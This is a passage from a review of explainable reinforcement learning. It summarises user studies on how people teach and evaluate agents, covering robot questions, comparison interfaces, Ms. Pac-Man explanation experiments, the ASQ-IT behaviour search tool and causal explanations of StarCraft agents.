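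Comparisons were less physically tiring than demonstrations. Participants who received explanations rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, while those in the first study rated guiding the arm at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but not significantly, and the two groups were different people.

### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

A robot's question can tell the teacher something even without an explanation. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The question that best settles the height might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that leaves them unstacked. A teacher who sees this question will think the robot is still confused about stacking.

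They model this inference by assuming that people expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned. For each feature, they take the average and the spread of what the robot would do now, and compare them with the average and spread of the two options:

likelihood of a question ∝ e^(−squared distance between the two sets of numbers)

Suppose the robot would always stack the dishes (a stacking distance of 0 with no spread) and carry them at an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question with two stacked options at heights of 0.2 and 0.8 has exactly these averages and spreads, so its distance from them is 0 and the likelihood is proportional to 1. If one option instead leaves the dishes at a stacking distance of 1, the average and the spread for stacking both become 0.5. The squared distance is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the likelihood falls to 0.61. Habibian and colleagues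 choose questions by adding two scores, one for how much the robot should learn from the answer and one for how accurately the person should be able to infer what the robot knows.

In an online survey, 50 people watched short sequences of questions and rated how well the robot understood each of three preferences. They correctly recognised which preferences it was unsure about. But Habibian and colleagues chose all the questions to be as revealing as possible, so the survey didn't compare them with ordinary ones. In simulations, simulated people learned no more about the robot's knowledge from ordinary informative questions than from random ones. With the combined method, the robot learned as fast as it did with ordinary informative questions, and the simulated people stayed informed. However, they interpreted questions by the same formula that the robot used to choose them, which favours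 the method. Habibian and colleagues also report in-person studies that support the combined method.

This approach needs no language, but when the most informative question is misleading, the robot has to ask a less informative one. A robot that can name the feature could ask the most informative question and add a sentence to prevent the misunderstanding.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) looks at a teacher whose idea of what the robot knows is out of date. For example, several family members might teach a household robot to set the table. One shows it where the mug goes, and another, who was out at the time, later teaches it the same thing again.

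In their method, the teacher chooses the comparisons. A robot that chooses its own comparison doesn't know the answer, so on average it can at best halve the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the goal can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of them. This advantage shrinks if the teacher doesn't know what the robot has already learned, so before each turn the robot shows the teacher a pair of arrangements with the better one marked. It can choose the pair that best summarises its own beliefs, or the pair it thinks will do the most to correct the teacher's idea of those beliefs.

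In simulations with 20 features, a robot that asked its own questions needed about 32 rounds to reach a set standard. Teachers who always knew what it had learned so far needed 16, and four teachers who took turns without knowing what the others had taught needed 22. Corrections aimed at the teacher's beliefs reduced the 22 rounds to about 19, but summaries of the robot's own beliefs didn't help.

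In a study where 101 participants took turns with a simulated second teacher, the targeted corrections improved what the robot finally learned. The improvement was small, at 0.30 standard deviations over no statement and 0.24 over a summary. On a measure of what participants contributed in their own turns, the corrections did better than no statement but not better than the summary. Participants also completed rounds in which the robot asked the questions, but Mirenzi and Admoni don't analyse these, so it is unclear whether people teach better when they choose the comparisons themselves.

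### A signal that the agent is learning at all

Some teachers have a more basic problem. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went through 816 statements by people who had watched agents learn, and found that observers often mistook exploration or failure for a lack of learning. A teacher who thinks this may intervene just when the agent is making progress. The researchers propose a signal called Insight, which they compare to a person's "Aha!" moment:

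Insight = average size of the prediction error over the last N steps

The prediction error is the quantity in brackets in the Q-learning formula, which was −5 when the delivery robot overrated the left branch. Insight uses the absolute value of each error, because the robot can learn as much from an outcome that is worse than expected as from one that is better. If the errors on the four other recent steps were 0, 1, 0 and 0, Insight is the average over all five steps, (5 + 1)/5 = 1.2.

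Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal on a simulated cleaning robot that had to collect dirt and avoid vases. Insight peaked early in training, before the robot's rewards visibly rose, and then faded as its behaviour settled. But it stayed high around the vases, because the robot learned to avoid them and so never got enough experience there for its estimates to become accurate.

Teachers haven't yet been shown the signal. It is faithful to the agent's computation, but it measures surprise, which doesn't always mean the agent is learning. If a puddle traps the delivery robot on 30% of its crossings, each crossing turns out better or worse than the average the robot expects. The error therefore never disappears, and Insight would still indicate progress long after the robot had learned the risk. The signal also doesn't identify what the agent is learning, so a teacher could use it to decide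 whether to wait but not what to demonstrate next.

### Interfaces for comparing behaviour

Teachers can also get an overview of what the agent does and choose where to give feedback. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges all recent clips of an agent in a circular chart, with similar clips next to each other. Grey lines connect clips where several copies of the reward model disagree, which shows the teacher where the system is uncertain. Coloured lines mark comparisons the teacher has already made. The teacher can then judge one group of clips against another. The interface hides the predicted rewards so that people don't adjust their preferences to match the model's.

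Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, for 21 minutes using it and another 21 minutes using ordinary pairs.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences contrary to the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time. This overstates the number of decisions people made, because the program turns each group comparison into several pairs. Judging eight clips against five, for example, counts as eight preferences. The robot learned more from groups in seven of the ten cases, but Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more useful but harder to use, and it took more mental effort.

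The paper also reports a larger improvement, 69.34%, with simulated teachers. When the researchers limited every method to the same number of preferences, groups chosen by the program did worse than pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated teacher who could see the whole range of behaviour did slightly, but not significantly, better than pairs. Much of the benefit of groups therefore seems to come from extra data, and choosing varied comparisons may add to it. However, the simulated teacher knew the true rewards when choosing, unlike a person looking at a chart of clips.

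Neither interface in that study explained why the agent acted as it did. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) offers software that can add such explanations to the comparisons. The software trains agents on people's preferences and can run an explanation method on each clip before people judge it. It comes with three methods, and researchers can add others, such as saliency maps and policy summaries.

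Chouliaras and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout using programs instead of human teachers, and tested the website with up to 1,000 scripted users. The explanations made training take longer but couldn't affect the results, because the programs chose the clip with the higher true score and didn't use the explanations.

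## Evaluation: what people can tell about a Ms. Pac-Man agent

After training, the agent has to be evaluated, and Retzlaff and colleagues assign this task to RL specialists and domain experts. They can't tell from a good score alone what the agent is pursuing, so they need other evidence. Researchers have tested how well explanations convey an agent's goals, mostly in studies where members of the public watch agents play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. In these studies, explanations go only from the agent to the human.

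The player in Ms. Pac-Man moves through a maze, eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the four large power pills briefly turns the ghosts blue and edible. A dot earns 10 points and a power pill 50, while four blue ghosts eaten in a row earn 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Agents with different rewards therefore develop visibly different habits. Several teams used this game, so their techniques can be roughly compared.

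### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents with different rewards ("XRL" stands for explainable reinforcement learning):

- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat power pills and ghosts: +1 for each power pill and each blue ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for every step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

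They showed 100 people a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and asked which of the four goals that agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

- A similar-situation clip is a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training.
- A reward forecast gives the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps, as a chart with a description.
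- A sentence names the agent's next action.
- A saliency map, made with SARFA, highlights what most affected the choice of that action.

The forecasts build on *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024). A forecast takes a Q-value, which is a single number, and splits it up by time. The delivery robot's value of 4 for the right branch becomes −1 for each of the first five minutes and +9 for the sixth, when the robot earns 10 for the delivery. The left branch's value of 1 becomes −1, −1 and +3, where the +3 accounts for both the delivery and the risk of getting stuck.

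| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation clip | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Towers and colleagues count only the clips as better than chance, because only the clips beat 25% for all four goals. People shown the forecasts also did better overall than luck would explain, but mostly because of one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life, probably because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards. For the other three goals, their accuracy averaged about 30%.

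With the sentences, people did well only on the survival agent, answering correctly 46.5% of the time, partly because they tended to answer "survive". They gave that answer 144 times out of 400, so someone who gave it equally often without reading the explanation would have been right about the survival agent 36% of the time.

With clips, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four answers right. With each of the other explanations, five to nine did, and about five would have by guessing. Even with clips, more participants mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that hunts pills and ghosts (46) than identified it correctly (41).

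The comparison has two weaknesses: Towers had helped develop both of the methods that performed best, and a question about long-term goals favours explanations that look beyond the next action. Unlike the other explanations, the clips simply show the agent playing. No group watched the agent play on from the current moment without an explanation, so the study can't show whether finding a similar moment in the training record added anything. Anyone evaluating a real agent should probably watch it play before trying anything more elaborate.

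### Why saliency maps misled people

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often took the dot-eater for the hunter, the hunter for the survivor, the survivor for the hunter, and the agent that was trying to die for the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues suggest that a map works only if the network relies on the objects that people think matter for the goal, and that otherwise people will consistently pick the wrong goal.

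A highlighted ghost, like the shaded puddle in the delivery robot's camera image, doesn't show what the agent intends to do. The agent may be chasing the ghost, fleeing from it or trying to run into it, and these correspond to three of the four goals.

The maps didn't help people identify the agents' goals, but the evidence that they misled people is weaker than it looks. If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), and 22.5% isn't reliably below the 25% expected from guessing. The clearest sign that the maps misled people comes from the agent that was trying to die, for which 37 people chose "eat dots" and 25 chose the next most popular answer.

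An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), similarly found that saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting Pac-Man's behaviour.

Saliency maps can help when the fault is tied to a particular place on the screen. Greydanus and colleagues showed non-experts a Breakout agent that relied on hint pixels, small dots added to the picture that indicated good moves. After watching ordinary video, 67.7% thought the agent mainly used the ball, but after seeing the saliency maps, 67.7% correctly named the hint pixels. The participants only had to see which part of the screen the agent was using, and a sound agent would have no reason to use the dots.

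### Confidence without accuracy

With the clips, accuracy rose with people's confidence, from 31% when they felt unconfident to 60% when they felt very confident. With the sentences, accuracy was about 29% when people felt unconfident, neutral or confident, and 21% when they felt very confident. With saliency maps, people were confident in nearly half their answers, but those answers were no better than guesses.

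For someone who has to approve an agent, this is worse than an explanation they know is confusing, because an evaluator who feels sure of a wrong answer has no reason to run more tests.

Some of the errors may have come from the survey itself. Several participants wrote that they found the task or the explanations confusing, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The median participant finished in 14 minutes. People who took longer tended to do better overall, but the correlation was weak (0.325).

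### Choosing which moments to show

A similar-situation clip explains one moment. Someone who wants an overview of the agent faces the problem that most of its play is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method that selects the moments where the most is at stake:

importance of a state = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

This is essentially the measure VIPER uses to pick training states for its decision trees, so the fork in the delivery robot's route again scores 3 and a straight path scores close to 0.

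The program lets the agent play and keeps a short list of the most important states, typically five. When it finds a more important state, it replaces the least important one on the list. It then shows each state in a short clip that includes what happened just before and after. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, to avoid filling the summary with nearly identical clips.

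In two experiments with 88 participants in total, people judged which of two Ms. Pac-Man agents played better. They did better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play, and better still with its more varied version.

The Atari version of the game required a change to the formula. Its nine actions include diagonals that often do the same thing as a straight move, and an agent may learn to ignore some of them. The Q-value of an action that the agent hardly ever tries can be almost anything, so Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, replaced the lowest value with the second highest. With made-up values:

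| Situation | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost approaching at a junction | 40 | 15 | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Empty corridor | 40 | 38 | 2 (hardly ever tried) | 38 | 2 |

The original formula would show the corridor first, and the new one would show the junction. But the new formula can fail too. If the agent gives "left" and "up-left" the same value because both move it left, the difference is 0 even when every other direction is fatal.

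Huber and colleagues tested these summaries on 133 people, with and without saliency maps laid over the video. One agent had learned from the normal score, another from power pills alone, and the third from the score with a large penalty for being caught. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also chose an agent to play for them.

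| | Random clips | Random clips with saliency | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Better player chosen | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The choice of clips mattered more than the saliency maps. Adding maps to clips of important moments changed almost nothing. Adding them to random clips seems to have helped people choose the better player, though not significantly. It also halved their score for picking objects, but the researchers tested only whether the maps helped, so they didn't check whether this drop was significant.

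The maps showed promise when people described the agents in their own words. Those who saw maps with the important moments scored 2.13, compared with 1.50 for those who saw the moments alone, though this difference wasn't quite significant either (p = 0.088). The people who saw the maps had noticed that the agents attended mainly to the area around Ms. Pac-Man.

In pilot studies, some people wrongly thought an agent was good when it hadn't yet learned what was important. Its attention was spread over the whole maze, so it seemed to them to take more into account.

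### Splitting the value into kinds of reward

Reward decomposition splits the same Q-value that a forecast splits by time, but it does so by source:

Q(state, action) = Q₁(state, action) + Q₂(state, action) + … + Qₙ(state, action)

Each term is the future reward the agent expects from one source, such as dots, power pills, blue ghosts or dying. The network has a separate output for each source, and each output learns only from that source's reward. The agent adds up the terms for each action and takes the action with the highest total. A bar chart of the terms therefore shows the numbers the agent uses to decide, which gives it higher fidelity than an explanation fitted afterwards.

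An evaluator can't get the bars from an ordinary trained agent, so the developers have to build support for them into the agent from the start, one or two phases before evaluation. The reward must also divide into parts that the person reading the chart understands.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested reward decomposition bars with 159 people in Ms. Pac-Man and 127 in a motorway simulation. Participants saw either random moments or moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, as videos without bars or as still pictures with bars. For each pair of rewards, such as dots and power pills, they had to say which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent.

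People who saw the bars got significantly more of these comparisons right in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS helped in Ms. Pac-Man but not on the motorway, and the bars helped about as much on random moments as on important ones. The choice of moments seemed to matter, though, when the bars were hard to tell apart. For one agent, which valued blue ghosts only slightly more than dots, 20% of answers about the ghosts were right with bars on random moments, compared with 31% with bars on important moments and 30% with clips of important moments without bars.

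Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. Participants had to say which reward the agent valued more, and the bars showed how much it valued each. The researchers also relied partly on the agents' Q-values to decide which answers were correct. They couldn't use the rewards alone, because the agent trained without special weights prioritized dots, which earn the least individually but are by far the most numerous. So the study shows that people can read the bars, but it is weaker evidence that the bars help people predict what an agent will do.

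### Generating pictures that change the agent's choice

A counterfactual image is easier to apply to a finished agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have found the route. The method generates an image of the same maze without the ghost, and there the agent takes the shortest route. This suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

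The method borrows from programs that turn photographs of horses into zebras while leaving the background alone. It works in steps:

1. The agent plays, and the program sorts the frames by the action the agent chose.
2. A generator network learns to turn a frame from one group, such as "up", into one that belongs to another, such as "right".
3. A second network penalises it if the result doesn't look like a real frame or doesn't look like one in which the agent would go right.
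4. A further penalty applies if translating the picture back doesn't restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

For the Pac-Man agents, the generated picture led to the intended action in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method. So about half of the better method's pictures were false explanations, because the agent wouldn't have done what the caption said. One likely reason is that an agent sees the last four frames so it can detect movement, while the method generates only one frame and repeats it four times.

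The pictures still helped. Participants saw five important moments for each of three agents and had to pick the object that mattered most to each agent. They averaged 0.8 points out of 3 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with the new one. The difference may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals, and this rule could only remove people from the groups that had them. The new-method group lost 7 of its 30 members and the control group lost none, so the people left in the new-method group may have been more diligent.

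The participants also chose which agent should play for them, once to score points and once to survive. Better understanding didn't lead to better choices, and the pictures made no difference.

| Agent rewarded for | Average score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Normal game points, mostly from blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Avoiding death by ghosts | 944 | 6,490 |

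The cautious agent survived about nine times as long as the others but scored the least. Huber and colleagues note that people often assume an agent that survives longer will score more. Someone could therefore fully understand that this agent avoids ghosts and still pick it for the wrong task, because choosing well also requires knowing the game.

The researchers compare their result with earlier ones and report that people achieved 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50% with counterfactual images and 60% with reward decomposition. (The 1.65 points out of 3 would be 55%.) The tasks differed, so this ranking is weak evidence about which technique works better. Septon's participants chose between three answers, so guessing would have given them 33%. In the counterfactual study, picking one of the six listed objects at random would have earned a point 17% of the time. Relative to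 guessing, counterfactual images did at least as well as reward decomposition.

Retzlaff and colleagues recommend neither technique for evaluation, but these studies are a reason to consider both, as long as someone checks that each generated picture changes the agent's action.

### Replacing clips with text

Retzlaff and colleagues recommend written summaries for evaluation. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write them. They tested this in simple grid worlds instead of Ms. Pac-Man, so the results aren't directly comparable with the others. A program records 50 episodes and describes every observation and action in words. From this record, the language model writes ten summaries of the agent's habits, and the program chooses one that is neither too general nor too specific.

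Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning checked the generated summaries by watching videos of the agents and writing their own. The generated summaries covered about 81% of the students' points, and the students confirmed about 82% of the generated points, with half credit for partial matches. They all rejected the claim that an agent frequently checked for walls.

In a study with 192 participants, 75.5% considered text summaries better than HIGHLIGHTS clips for understanding an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent out of three, their accuracy didn't differ significantly between text and clips for any of the agents. For a short-sighted agent, they were more confident with the text.

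Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent did something. But the language model had access only to the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not to its network. The text could describe a pattern, such as the agent's tendency to turn right at walls, but any reason it gave was inferred from behaviour. People watching the clips would also have had to infer the agent's reasons, but they might have been more aware that they were doing so.

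### Testing understanding instead of asking about it

In these studies, people's opinions of an explanation poorly reflected what they had learned from it. Towers's participants gave reward forecasts the lowest rating for understanding, although the forecasts led to the second-highest accuracy. They rated the sentences almost as high as the clips, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the clips. In the counterfactual study, people who saw no counterfactual images were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's images (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), even though they scored lower.

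A research team that relied on ratings would have kept the sentences and dropped the forecasts. Ratings and complaints shouldn't count as evidence of understanding, but they are still useful. Ratings can show whether people would be willing to use an explanation, and complaints can reveal what to improve, such as the visual glitches that bothered people in the counterfactual images.

Gyevnar and Towers point out that asking people to predict an agent's next action may reveal little if the agent takes thousands of actions to reach its goal. Asking people to identify the goal covers the whole game, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Gyevnar and Towers also suggest a test between these two, which asks what the agent will try to achieve in its next few moves. This would suit an evaluator who wonders why a robot took a detour, but researchers have no agreed way to determine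 the correct answer.

The test also works for other kinds of model. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 20 people looked at sets of four language-model responses and picked the objective that best described each set from four options, one correct and three decoys.

Evaluators usually know what reward the agent received and need to find out whether it learned to earn that reward in a way that will fail elsewhere. A person could identify the agent's goal correctly and still miss this fault. For example, a Pong agent that follows the ball has the same goal as one that follows the opponent's paddle. A better test would plant a fault in some agents and ask people which ones they would release. The Breakout study with the hint pixels comes closest to this.

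### From crowd workers to specialists and domain experts

Almost everyone in these studies was an online worker who had learned about the explanations a few minutes earlier. RL specialists would probably do better with the technical formats, such as the reward forecasts that gave Towers's participants trouble. Those forecasts require some knowledge of how agents learn, and specialists work with expected rewards every day.

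In the 2021 saliency study, saliency maps may have helped people with AI experience. Of the 17 people comparing agents who had taken a course on AI or done research in it, the four who saw HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps chose correctly in an average of 2.5 out of 3 comparisons, while the five who saw HIGHLIGHTS alone averaged only 1.6. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. In Towers's study, all the participants' personal details together, including knowledge of AI and of the game, explained only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy.

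For one agent in the SySLLM study, the generated summary covered 50% of one specialist's points, 64% of another's and 92% of a third's. The three specialists had evidently noticed different things about the same agent, which is a reason to have more than one person evaluate an agent.

The results provide less evidence about domain experts, because anyone can learn the rules of Ms. Pac-Man from a short tutorial, so the game hardly tests the knowledge that makes a forester or a doctor worth consulting. Only the task of choosing an agent for points or for survival depended on such knowledge, and explanations didn't help with it. A domain expert might do much better, because someone who knows the task can judge whether an agent's priorities suit it. But experts also have firm expectations about what matters, and if saliency maps mislead people who expect the network to rely on different information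 than it does, experts may be at least as likely to be misled as anyone else.

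## Evaluation: letting people put questions to an agent

In the Ms. Pac-Man studies, the researchers decided what people saw. But a forester who wants to know how a robot handles a muddy slope learns little from clips of it crossing level ground. Several systems therefore let people choose what is explained. Retzlaff and colleagues recommend this kind of two-way explanation for evaluation. In these systems, people can only ask questions, and the answers don't change the agent.

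### Turning a question into a search

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for searching an agent's behaviour. The main example is an agent driving a car on a simulated four-lane motorway. The tool records the agent's driving and labels every frame with features a domain expert chose in advance, such as the lane and whether the car is behind another one. It needs no access to the agent's network.

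In early trials, people used their own words to describe the behaviour they wanted to see, but their descriptions were often too vague to search for. For example, one person watching an agent play the game Frogger wrote "The Frog can jump longer". The final version uses drop-down menus for the start of the clip, its end and a constraint on what happens in between. On the motorway, the menus allow 30,000 different queries.

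Suppose an evaluator wants to see how the agent moves from the top lane to the bottom lane while following another car the whole way.

1. She selects "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" stays constant.
2. The program turns this into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time: (lane 1 AND behind) AND NEXT (behind UNTIL lane 4). The first frame has to show the agent in lane 1 behind a car. From the second frame on, it has to stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4.
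3. The program converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a recording frame by frame and signals when it has found a match.
4. It reads the recording forwards to find where a match ends, then backwards to find where it starts.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind another car | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

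Here the forward pass stops at frame 5 and the backward pass at frame 2, so the evaluator sees frames 2 to 5. If she had asked for "behind" to change instead, the clip would have continued to frame 6, where the agent no longer has a car in front of it. The search takes about 0.2 seconds on average, which is less time than converting the formula takes.

The tool can show only what the agent did while the program was recording. If a search finds nothing, the agent may be unable to do what the evaluator asked for, or the situation may never have come up. Since every result ends in lane 4, this query can't find failed attempts to reach it.

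Amitai and colleagues first tested whether lay people could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online, trained them for about ten minutes and asked them six multiple-choice questions, such as which query would produce a given clip. Participants did better than chance on all six, and on four of them about 90% answered correctly. Nearly all the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint. But recognising the right query out of four is easier than coming up with a useful one.

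### Finding a planted fault

In a second study, the researchers interviewed 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course on AI or machine learning. They planted a fault in the motorway agent so that it drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other cars.

Eight students used ASQ-IT. The other five could watch up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments where the most is at stake. All 13 saw two clips of the fault, suggested possible triggers, and then tested their ideas with their tool. They got 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 if it was among several guesses and 1 if they were partly right. The final answer had to be a single trigger.

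| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students who gave the exact trigger in the end | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

The students with ASQ-IT could look for evidence against their ideas. One of them suspected the right trigger, searched for it, and then searched for cars above another car in any lane. The same student also tested lane 2 on its own and quickly ruled it out. Another began with a mistaken theory about speed and found the trigger after nine queries and 72 clips. The students with HIGHLIGHTS could not choose which clips they saw. One said that even a hundred videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute".

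Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS students replaced the correct trigger with a vaguer one, while no ASQ-IT student finished with a lower score than they started with. The scoring slightly exaggerates this contrast, because a student who first scored 2 for several guesses had to finish with 3, 1 or 0. With so few people, the difference between four in eight for ASQ-IT and one in five for HIGHLIGHTS could also easily be chance. The ASQ-IT students were more satisfied too, but Towers and colleagues found that most ratings of this kind did not correlate with accuracy.

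### Why the agent did one thing and not another

Clips can show an evaluator that the car starts crashing in lane 2, but not why. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), people could pause a video game and question the bot playing it. Of these users, 69% preferred to ask only "Why didn't you?" questions, so they could compare the bot's action with the one they considered best.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, answer "why?" and "why not?" questions with a causal model. They tested it on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build up a base and an army to destroy the enemy's. In their simplified version, the agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train soldiers and attack. The researchers draw a graph by hand to show which quantities affect which others. One chain in it is:

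build a supply depot → more supply depots → more soldiers → more enemy units and buildings destroyed

While the agent trains, the program uses the agent's experience to fit an equation for each arrow. For example, one equation describes how the number of supply depots depends on the number of workers when the agent builds a depot. Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks.

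1. The program follows the arrows from each of the two actions to the reward. The chain for barracks also leads through the number of soldiers.
2. It uses the equations to calculate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot, and barracks would have made sense with three.
3. It keeps only what differs between the two cases, here the number of depots, and adds the goal. The answer is that a supply depot is preferable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

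If a chain is long, the answer leaves out the middle and gives only the immediate effect and the last step before the reward.

In the study, 120 people watched five clips of the agent, and most could ask about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They earned 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

| What people received | Average score out of 16 |
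|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| The quantity that each action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal explanation with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |

The causal explanation did significantly better than the first two, but not significantly better than the version with more detail. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people who only watched the video learned almost nothing that helped them predict the agent.

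People also found the causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the simpler explanations, though they didn't report understanding significantly more. Compared with video alone, the causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. Trust didn't differ significantly on any measure. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people might need more interaction, or that the agent wasn't a trustworthy player. If the agent wasn't trustworthy, the result is reassuring, because an explanation of a weak agent shouldn't make people trust it more.

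The study gives stronger evidence that the explanations help than that asking for them does. People in the main causal group who asked more questions didn't predict the agent any better, and no group received the same explanations without having to ask.

A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers points out that the method also has a problem with fidelity. The equations describe how the game works, so they show why an action would be good rather than why the agent chose it. A causal model of Pong would presumably explain each paddle movement as a way to return the ball, even if the agent was following the opponent's paddle.

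### Adding the next step

The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), takes its reasons from a small decision tree that imitates the agent, then uses the causal graph to remove any that are irrelevant to the action. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the earlier equations did in all six tasks tested. It was right 97% of the time in StarCraft II but only 68% of the time in a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, so explanations there would often give reasons for something the agent didn't do.

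The researchers also collected 240 explanations that 30 people had written about StarCraft agents. These often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as building barracks so that the agent can train soldiers. The researchers describe this pattern as "A enables B, and B causes C" and call B the distal action. A neural network trained on the agent's past games predicts the distal action. The earlier method would answer that the agent trains soldiers to have more of them. The new method adds that the agent still has too few and that more soldiers will enable it to attack.

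Ninety people tried the explanations in three scenarios. In the battle and rescue scenarios, they predicted the agent's next action. In the third, they worked with the agent to build something and chose their own next action. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal explanation | Distal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
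| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two figures for causal explanations in the battle scenario.)

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they were significantly better than causal ones only when people worked with the agent. The researchers don't know why. A likely reason is that the joint task was to build a series of structures in the right order, and distal explanations show people which step makes the next one possible. If so, distal explanations may be more useful to a teammate in deployment than to an evaluator.

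Both methods need someone to draw a graph, which may be impractical for larger tasks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data instead. Like the readable Pong agent, it still needs a list of meaningful quantities to start from.

### Showing what the agent expected

A user who has bought a finished robot can't retrain it and gains little from hearing that its reward was badly chosen, but may be able to change its surroundings, for example by moving a table or turning on a light. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* therefore answers "why didn't you do that?" with a picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the agent to do it. In the paper's example, a user doesn't realise that the colour of a pallet affects a robot's behaviour. The picture shows the pallet in the colour the robot expects, so the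 user can change the pallet to match.

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers add a second model that works backwards:

1. The user names the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary world model predicts what would have happened next.
3. The reverse model starts from that outcome and predicts the state before it, in which the agent would have preferred the action.

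The reverse model trains on the agent's own experience in reverse order, so it tends to fill in the circumstances in which the agent normally took the action. If the agent only ever picked up a mug from the counter, the picture will show a mug on the counter.

To test this, they trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world, using a fictional recipe with ingredients such as lava. They then changed something in the world so that the agent failed or took a detour. Seventy people saw a video and four snapshots of each attempt, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot. Participants had to pick which object caused the trouble and what had happened to it. There were 16 combinations, so guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

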